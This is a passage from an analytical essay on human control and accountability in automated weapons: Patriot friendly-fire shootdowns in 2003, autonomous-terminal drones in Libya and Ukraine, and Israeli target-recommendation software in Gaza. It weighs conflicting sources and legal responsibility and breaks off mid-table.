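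A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. This made sense in a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns, and Hawley calls its logic "brittle" because it handles unusual cases badly. In automatic mode, operators also have few points at which they can influence an engagement without stopping it.

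When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to intercept Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles and the calculations were too fast and complex for people to do themselves. The Army left the war convinced that automatic mode worked, then reduced both the experience of its crews and the training it gave them. American policy still makes an exception for supervised defences against attacks that leave people too little time to respond. Automatic mode meets a real need, but a setting that suits a salvo of ballistic missiles may work badly in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

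During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. To take invented figures, if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations, two million observations would produce two false alarms on average.

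American batteries made eleven engagements in the invasion, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives this as a rate of 18 per cent. Because enemy missiles were so rare, the software could classify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases in which a battery fired. A crew that had heard only how reliable the system was would have had no reason to expect this.

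### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, as the aircraft descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The board examined the wreckage and the flight recorder and had statements from American and British witnesses.

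The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered an IFF query. The Tornado's descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, so the crew's display showed a missile heading straight for their radar. They queried the track, got no reply and launched.

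The software's classification of a target also determined who could decide to fire. Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this campaign, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. An American general's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriots. Once the software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement let the crew in the van fire without asking either headquarters, and the crew made the decision to launch.

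IFF failed on both the battery and the Tornado. The battery could send encrypted queries (Mode 4), but the Tornado did not answer them, most likely because its IFF had lost power without the cockpit instruments showing it. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery could not check because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They probably would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, and the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission.

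According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first warning and the time left after the software had assigned a label, but neither source explains its figure. The board's figure seems more reliable because it comes from an inquiry into this accident, while Hawley mentions his only in passing.

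The board listed eight contributory factors. The last column addresses how far the crew controlled each one, which the board did not consider.

| Factor | What the board found | Could the crew have changed it that night? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | No |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft | No |
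| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | In part, by waiting |
| Battery operating alone | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery | No |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes | Perhaps, though poor communications may have made the codes hard to get |
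| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that its crew did not know about | No |
| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach | No |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance for aircraft flying without IFF was misleading | No |

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew had full formal authority, since nobody else had to approve the shot. In practice, they could only fire or wait a few more seconds, and they believed that a missile was homing in on the radar beside them and had been taught by their instructors not to wait.

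On the public evidence, the software made the identification and people fired the missile. The British board wrote that the crew launched it and had a minute to decide. Popular accounts often say the machine fired by itself, a confusion encouraged by the board's criticism of the battery's "autonomous" operation. The board meant that the crew was working without a proper link to its headquarters, but FlightGlobal (2004) described a system "operating in autonomous mode". Other evidence does point to heavy automation. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, named the automated engagement mode as a possible cause in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, and the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". Hawley also traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. None of this establishes that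 the missile was launched without an order.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion than the British. It said the Tornado's transponder had failed, leading Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shot, but defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Explaining the shootdown by the transponder alone leaves out everyone who wrote the criteria, the rules and the training.

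### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they had crews put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could then pick out a target but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready. This compromise kept the speed of automatic mode and added a human step. It also meant that, once the system had picked out a target, an order to bring a launcher to ready was in effect an order to fire.

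On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq when the battalion's computers showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, it was a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the battalion post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The missile was a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker in the final approach. The seeker found one of the jets, and the missile hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

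Central Command published a different version in December 2004, preserved in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected what it took to be a missile, heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the battalion post ordered two missiles launched.

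The accounts differ on two points. According to Central Command, the radars detected a real aircraft, people misidentified it, and the battalion post ordered a launch. According to Hawley, the track was false from the start and the order was only to get ready. The second difference is easier to explain, because the order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire, and a short public summary could easily have described it as one. Such a summary is less likely to have left out the interference by accident. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

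Central Command is the more authoritative source, since it was describing an official investigation. But its summary did not explain how trained operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile, and Hawley's account does. Hawley also had unusual access. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's team to study the shootdowns, and they read documents from the classified inquiries. Hawley had a stake in the answer, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. On balance, his version of the order is more convincing, mainly because it includes a specific and rather embarrassing mechanism that nobody would have needed to invent.

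If he is right about the interference too, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because both crews were seeing the same false signal. IFF would have been little help either. A crew querying an empty point in the sky gets no reply, and it would expect none from a ballistic missile.

His account also changes the understanding of what the tactical director decided. The director had the authority to order an engagement but believed he had not yet used it. Because of the mode the batteries were in, his preparation had the effect of an order to fire. In the Tornado case the crew fired on a false identification, whereas here a person may have caused a launch without meaning to order one.

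Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because he did not stop the missile after launch. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. Hawley seems right, at least if the director did not realise that his order would fire a missile. In that case, the director would have had to notice the launch, work out that the track was false and order an abort in the short time before the missile arrived.

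It is unclear whether he received the reprimand. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone. Senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation, or the spokeswoman may not have counted a reprimand as punishment, since the Army can treat it as an administrative measure. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

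### Taking the authority back

The first major change came during the war. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise every engagement. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this, so the new rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. The rule protected aircraft very well, but the risk to troops on the ground was never tested because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. As of 2017 the Air Force still held the authority.

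Crews then changed how they used the system. In a 2003 briefing, the Army advised units to operate Patriot manually instead of automatically and to avoid leaving batteries to work alone, as reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army also recommended marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft and acknowledged that exercises in the region had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board had a similar complaint about Mode 4, whose failures were familiar from many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

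The board recommended software, displays and training that would give operators more control. It finished in June 2004, several months before Hawley's team briefed the Army on its own, similar findings, so their agreement is good evidence. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

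Training was harder to change. According to Hawley's 2007 report, operational tests before the war had revealed the classification errors, but the Army either did not tell the crews or took little effective action. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticised their practice as rote drills. Crews learned to perform a fixed sequence of steps quickly, which is of little use when the system has misclassified the object on the screen.

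The Army then tested new software together with a larger command team at battalion level, the Fire Coordination Center, which was to take over the decision to fire from the two people in the van. The team was modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. This gives some cause for concern, because the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis cruiser. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He partly blamed the test unit's training, so the result may not be a fair measure of the new design.

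By 2017 he saw some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its setting. This describes automatic mode well but slightly overstates the case for semi-automatic mode, where nothing fires if the operator, however poorly trained, doesn't press the button.

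False tracks remained a problem. In 2016 the Army began testing another software version intended to reduce them, with better aircraft identification and Mode 5, a newer form of identification friend or foe (IFF), according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

### Recent shootdowns

A recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, which uses Patriots, has raised the question again. The American and Kuwaiti governments had acknowledged the incident but not explained it when New Lines published *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Anonymous sources had told the *Wall Street Journal* that American-made equipment operated by Kuwait was to blame, but this does not establish that a Patriot fired, or in which mode.

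On 22 December 2024, during a campaign against Houthi forces in Yemen, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The incident involved neither Patriot nor Phalanx. The Navy published its investigation a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). According to a Navy statement quoted by Janes, the investigation cited too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably meant people willing to challenge a mistake.

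As in 2003, people had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group's military lawyer was one of the first to notice the error, after seeing friendly symbols on what others had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy relieved the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025, and has declined to say what other action it took to hold people accountable.

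## Drones that complete an attack without a radio link: Libya and Ukraine

A Patriot operator whose battery is in automatic mode can still watch the screen and stop a launch. The pilot of a small attack drone may lose the ability to see or stop an attack, because a jammer near the target can cut off both the video he steers by and his commands with several hundred metres to go. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone the rest of the way without him.

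Both armies in Ukraine now use drones that can complete an attack without a radio link. The most famous claim about such a weapon concerns Libya. A 2021 United Nations report led to headlines about killer robots that went far beyond what was in the report.

### A marked target and a searched area

In the simpler kind of attack, the pilot flies the drone towards the enemy, or it follows a route loaded before take-off. The pilot sees a truck on his screen and marks it. The software stores the truck's appearance and, in each new video frame, looks for the closest match near the truck's last position. If the match drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. The software repeats this many times a second, without needing the radio link, until the drone hits something.

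Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th "Raid" regiment, called this "target lock" in a Business Insider interview relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He said links also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break that link. Units can also add the function to existing drones. The TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, tracks the target the operator has selected and finishes the attack if the link breaks, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

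A drone can also search for targets in an area someone has assigned. If its program was trained on pictures of many trucks, it attacks whatever looks enough like one. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes software that compares camera images with preloaded examples and steers towards a match. He adds that it does not "understand" the situation as an operator would.

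People easily confuse these two drones because both complete the attack alone. What a person has decided, and can still undo, is different.

| | Pursuing a marked target | Searching for a class of target |
|---|---|---|
| What a person decides | To attack this truck | To attack trucks in this area, on this flight |
| What the software decides | Which part of the next frame is still the truck | Whether an object is a truck, and which truck to hit |
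| What a person can cancel while the link works | The lock or the whole attack | The search, or the dive if the drone shows what it has found |
| What a person can cancel after the link fails | Nothing | Nothing |
| A typical mistake | The lock slips to a similar vehicle nearby | The drone picks a civilian truck, a friendly one or a decoy |

A designer can partly address the fourth row by programming the drone to abandon the attack if it loses sight of its target or flies for too long. But someone wrote those rules beforehand, and they won't stop the drone if a child walks up to the truck.

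The officer who launches a searching drone is in much the same position as a captain who enables a Phalanx gun, except that the drone may be far away when it picks a target. Another expert interviewed by UNN says that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In early 2020, forces led by Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, were besieging Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey supported the government with frigates, air defences, drones and advisers. On 27 March the government announced a counteroffensive. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, tracked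 down and attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then destroys itself by hitting it. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that one soldier can operate.

The report became famous for a sentence where the panel wrote that operators had programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

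Soldiers have long used "fire and forget" for missiles that follow a target chosen before launch. The extra word "find" implies a search, which would put the Kargu-2 in the right-hand column of the table. But the only property the panel describes is the ability to attack without a data link, which a drone that pursues a marked target also has. Although the panel may have known more than it wrote, its sentence does not establish which kind of weapon it was describing.

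The passage also does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone on its own. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and a statement about how operators had programmed a weapon does not record a particular attack. The panel gives no place, victim or launching unit. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dated the probable use to March 2020, but the only March date in the report's passage is the start of the offensive. The report's table of arms transfers lists 27 May as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2.

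The report does not say for certain that unsupervised systems killed people, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes. The text in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* agrees, but also says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from harassment by drones and autonomous weapons. That seems to be a misreading, because in the report those words follow a sentence about the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system, and apparently refer to lost vehicles. People may well have died in them, but the passage contains nothing closer to a death count.

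The evidence behind the passage is also thin. A general footnote to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two policy papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The sentence about data connectivity has no footnote of its own. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the panel gathered most of its material remotely because of the fighting and the pandemic. It asks how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could know that they were flying autonomously. This objection is strong but not quite decisive, since a technician who set up the drones could have told the panel how they worked.

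*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says it is impossible to say whether the strike crossed a threshold. It argues that the Kargu-2 would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon if it carried out every step of a strike and told many kinds of target apart, but would be closer to a heat-seeking missile if it only locked on and tracked.

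### The manufacturer's account, and the state the panel blamed

STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu, has described the drone in more than one way. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) carried a description that listed an "Autonomous and Precise Hit", onboard machine-learning algorithms and the ability to abort a mission in flight. After the UN report became news, chief executive Özgür Güleryüz told Nikkei Asia, as relayed by EurAsian Times, that an operator has to press a button and can cancel before the attack. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, says the operator "fully" performs the strike.

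These descriptions are compatible if "autonomous" in 2020 meant flying and tracking. They also fit a company trying first to impress buyers and later to calm critics. The abort function is weak evidence that an operator kept control, because an abort command normally has to reach the drone by radio. An operator could have had every power Güleryüz described and lost it when the signal was jammed.

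A newer brochure, STM's *Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System*, advertises a sensor that autonomously detects anything emitting radio signals, including air defences and the controllers of small drones. It says the strike keeps a man in the loop. Someone is usually holding a drone's controller, so the software in this version can find a person, but the operator still approves the strike.

İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the UN account. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. That may be true of Turkish troops, but the procedure may not have applied to Libyan fighters who had received Turkish weapons. Turkish military sources were more specific, telling Al-Monitor that the Kargu-2s flew themselves to their target areas in Libya and operators then decided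 whether to strike. I find this version the most plausible, mainly because it explains how someone might honestly have reported the drones as autonomous weapons. But the sources were anonymous and had an interest in saying that operators made the decision.

In its table of embargo violations, the panel lists Turkey as responsible for transferring the Kargu-2 to the government's forces. The panel notes that it does not blame a country merely for manufacturing a weapon, so this is a finding about delivery. It also found that Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had repeatedly breached their duty to cooperate by not answering its questions or by answering without detail.

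The panel made no finding about who launched a Kargu-2, who approved the attack or whether it was lawful. The 2011 Security Council resolution that imposed the embargo had also referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, so a court was available, but the panel's passage identified no victim or suspect for a prosecutor to start from.

### What Ukrainian drones do alone

There is more evidence from Ukraine, though most of it comes from people who fly, build or promote the drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" said that the drones have "task-level autonomy": automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking on by vision. UNIAN's *Має банк памʼяті*, citing Reuters, reports that thousands of Ukrainian drones have such guidance, but that its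 performance still varies with weather, terrain and jamming. RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* reports that Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems based on AI and machine vision to strike targets, though this count doesn't measure how often they use each one.

A pilot with the call sign "Meks" told Reuters that a strike at 20 kilometres would have failed without the guidance. His software has a memory bank of motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he sets a point two or three kilometres from the target, the drone adjusts itself to the target.

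Meks's description sounds like a target lock, but the distance makes this less clear. An object's width in a video picture is roughly *f* × *s* / *d* pixels, where *s* is its real width, *d* its distance and *f* a constant of the camera. With a hypothetical but ordinary wide-angle camera with *f* = 640, a six-metre truck is about 19 pixels wide at 200 metres and only about two at two kilometres, too few for anyone to recognise it. Meks may have had a zoom lens, or another drone may have been watching the vehicle for him. Otherwise he was marking a place and leaving the software to search a small area there for something vehicle-shaped.

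At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 300 metres in 12 seconds and the last 2.5 kilometres in 100 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that distance, no one can correct the decision to attack during that time.

By Ukraine's own account, Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 came closer to a real search. Ukrainian forces smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases and, by their count, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN reports that Ukraine said some of the drones used AI to continue along a planned route when they lost their signal, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. If so, the planners decided in advance to attack a kind of object in a particular place. The risk of hitting something civilian by mistake was comparatively low, because a bomber parked at a military airfield is hard to confuse with anything civilian, but it would be higher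 if the same method were used over a public road.

Officials have made broader claims. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in 24 Kanal's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте* that a drone can strike on its own after detecting a target, and that turrets and ground robots can hold positions and identify targets. He wants every front-line drone to have machine vision. The defence ministry says the LITAVR, a drone made by Ukraine's F-Drones, "identifies the target" and guides itself to impact. Neither Fedorov nor the ministry specifies in these statements whether a person has to confirm the target before the drone strikes.

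Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who studies these systems at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more restrained. Her CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds real progress in partial autonomy but describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration. She also told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. These judgements date from around early 2025, and the technology has moved on since. In 2026 one of UNN's experts said that AI selects and recognises the targets in practically every long-range drone strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units show. In October 2026 LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* reported that both sides were using more AI-equipped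 drones and discussed why jamming may be losing its effect on them. It also discussed decoys, which could be used against drones that look for a familiar shape.

### How often they hit

The most widely quoted success rate comes from Breaking Defense (2025), which drew on Bondar's work and described AI-guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. Ukraine had bought roughly 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 per cent of its total, and Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones.

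The article calls this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which does not follow from its own numbers. The fleet stays at two million, since ten thousand is 0.5 per cent of that and a million is half. If half the fleet becomes three or four times as accurate and the other half doesn't change, total hits rise to between two and two and a half times the original number.

That would still be a large gain, and it is believable because jamming brings down so many drones. A hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a threefold improvement is possible only if manually flown drones miss at least two times in three. But no published trial supports the ratio, which presumably varies with the crew, the drone and the jammer. The ratio also measures only whether drones reach their targets, and a drone that hits the wrong truck may count as a success, so the figure is almost irrelevant to the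 mistakes that matter under the law of war.

### Russian systems

In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that resists jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports their claim that it can strike autonomously after an operator has determined the target. By that description, the Tyuvik pursues a marked target much like a Ukrainian drone with a TFL-1.

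The V2U appears to go further. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls it "fully autonomous" and says Russia, unconstrained by Western ethical or regulatory limits, has come closest to a drone that can take a goal and work out how to achieve it. But it also says nobody has fielded a system that is truly autonomous from start to finish. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" describes the V2U's design or some of its functions rather than everything it does in combat. Evidence that the V2U can search for targets would not show who set the search area on a given day, or whether an operator was still connected when the drone dived.

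### Who chooses the target

Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers consistently say that humans remain involved in attacks. Zhluktenko says that every system on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable extent. Ukraine's council of arms makers told RBC-Ukraine for *Год до войны без людей* that in most combat systems the algorithm handles the heavy calculation and detection, while the commander or operator makes the final decision to fire. The military told Reuters that only a human decides on a strike.

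The agreement is some evidence, particularly because Zhluktenko has flown these drones and freely describes what they do on their own. But "most" and "to a considerable extent" allow for exceptions, and "commander or operator" covers two different arrangements. An officer may approve a vehicle and have the pilot carry out the order, or the pilot may have general permission to hunt in a sector and pick vehicles himself.

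Software also affects what the person choosing the target can see. Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a user delighted that the AI can spot and draw a square around a target a kilometre away that the human may not see at all. A pilot who accepts that square has approved the attack, but the program detected and perhaps identified the target, and the pilot may have no independent way to check either step before the radio link is lost.

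Less is public about the stage before the drone takes off. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management system, gives units a shared picture of the front. Fedorov says AI in Delta analyses large volumes of data, finds patterns and predicts what the enemy will do. He does not say who may approve a mark on Delta's map as a target, what checks come first or whether the system records who gave the approval. A prediction of where Russian trucks will be tomorrow could determine where a commander sends his drones, and therefore which trucks a pilot can consider attacking.

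Developers expect the pilot's job to become more like the commander's. Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the AI developer Winstars.AI, told RBC-Ukraine that people are moving from flying one drone to giving a task to a group of drones, with algorithms able to divide roles and routes among them. He sells such technology, but the Ukrainian army has its own reasons to want it, since it has fewer soldiers than Russia and each decision takes someone's time. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI as well as people may be making battlefield decisions as early as 2027. RBC-Ukraine also cites a Washington Post report that in late September 2026 American and Russian diplomats had a provision on human control of lethal AI removed from a UN draft.

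### Who answers under Ukrainian law

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I binds Ukrainian planners and commanders, and domestic rules place further duties on commanders. The armed forces' Internal Service Statute holds commanders responsible for their orders and the consequences, and a 2017 Ministry of Defence instruction requires them to apply the law of armed conflict when planning and fighting.

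The Criminal Code sets the penalties. Article 438 punishes those who commit war crimes and those who order them. Article 31-1, which parliament added in 2024 as Ukraine prepared to join the Rome Statute, covers command responsibility for international crimes. Article 425 punishes military officials whose negligence in service causes serious harm. None of these provisions has an exception for a weapon that was out of radio contact. Article 41 also makes soldiers liable for carrying out a plainly criminal order.

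Negligence seems the most natural charge against a commander who orders a drone to search for targets where it could easily mistake civilian vehicles for them, because prosecutors would not have to prove intent. If the drone was sent to look for trucks on a road full of civilian traffic, they could argue that the commander failed to consider what else it might mistake for a truck. It is unknown how a Ukrainian court would treat that argument. The International Criminal Court may be of little help for now, because Ukraine declared when it joined that for seven years it would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens. Lawyers disagree about how much that declaration achieves.

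No investigation made public so far, in Ukraine or Russia, appears to have depended on what a drone's onboard software selected. Secrecy and the war partly explain this, but attack drones also leave little evidence. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, investigators could replay the ship's tapes and compare them with the crew's memories. An attack drone usually destroys its own computer, and the pilot's recording stops when the link fails, just as the software takes over. Investigators would have to rely on whatever remained on the ground: the last frames before the picture broke up, the order that sent the drone, and the area and target types that someone entered before launch, if the unit kept them.

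## Gaza: Israeli software that proposes people and buildings as targets

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use programs that search surveillance data for people and buildings to attack in Gaza, and aircrews later bomb some of them. On the public evidence, all of these programs are decision-support systems. The dispute is over how much people still decided between a program's suggestion and the bombing, especially in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages.

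Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from Israeli soldiers who spoke anonymously, many of them to one journalist, Yuval Abraham. The IDF contradicts them in several published statements.

### Three programs

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to the IDF (2024), it combines data from separate databases and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group for an analyst to examine. The army first used it in 2021. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, its output reportedly includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Suggestions that pass an analyst's check go into a "target bank", according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

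+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published in late 2023 with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Gospel also recommended the homes of junior militants. Its sources said that the army bombed another class of targets, high-rises and public buildings known as "power targets", mainly to put pressure on civilians. The IDF's spokesperson counted 1,329 power targets among the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war, but the air force said that every attack had a legitimate military target.

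Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI had produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, compared with the 50 a year that people had once produced for Gaza. That rate alone can't explain the pace of the war. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, roughly four times the daily rate of the 2014 war. At the rate Kochavi gave, the software would have supplied 3,500 of them. The rest must have come from older lists, from people, or from software that had become much faster since 2021.

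In the soldiers' account, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) found the best technical evidence in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a close relative. The tool starts with a list of known militants, finds traits they share, and searches the rest of the population for those traits. A book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, suggests that these might include being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers then choose the score above which a person counts as a possible target.

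The technique is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the program has examples of militants but no confirmed examples of civilians. This makes its scores hard to interpret. Suppose a share *s* of people with certain traits are on the list of known militants, and the list contains a share *c* of all militants. If the list is a random sample of militants, the chance that a person with those traits is a militant is *s*/*c*. If *s* is 0.2, that chance is 40 per cent when *c* is 0.5 and 80 per cent when *c* is 0.25. Israel could only estimate *c*, and its list was probably far from random, since one officer said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

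The program called "Where's Daddy?" tracks people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does this, but not how it works. The program tracks phones, which people in a war lend, lose and swap. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, a soldier describes the bombing of a flat where the father had left his phone behind. The soldier said the man's two young daughters were at home and died, according to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). Other interviewees said the army listened to children's phones to learn whether their fathers were home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubling documentary 'NAZA' details Israel's AI-assisted airstrikes in Gaza* (2026).

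### Twenty seconds and 37,000 names

The central claims come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published again with Local Call, for which Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. In their account, Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the use of its lists without further review of the underlying intelligence. For a junior militant, the only remaining identity check was confirming that the person was a man, usually by listening to his voice.

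| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
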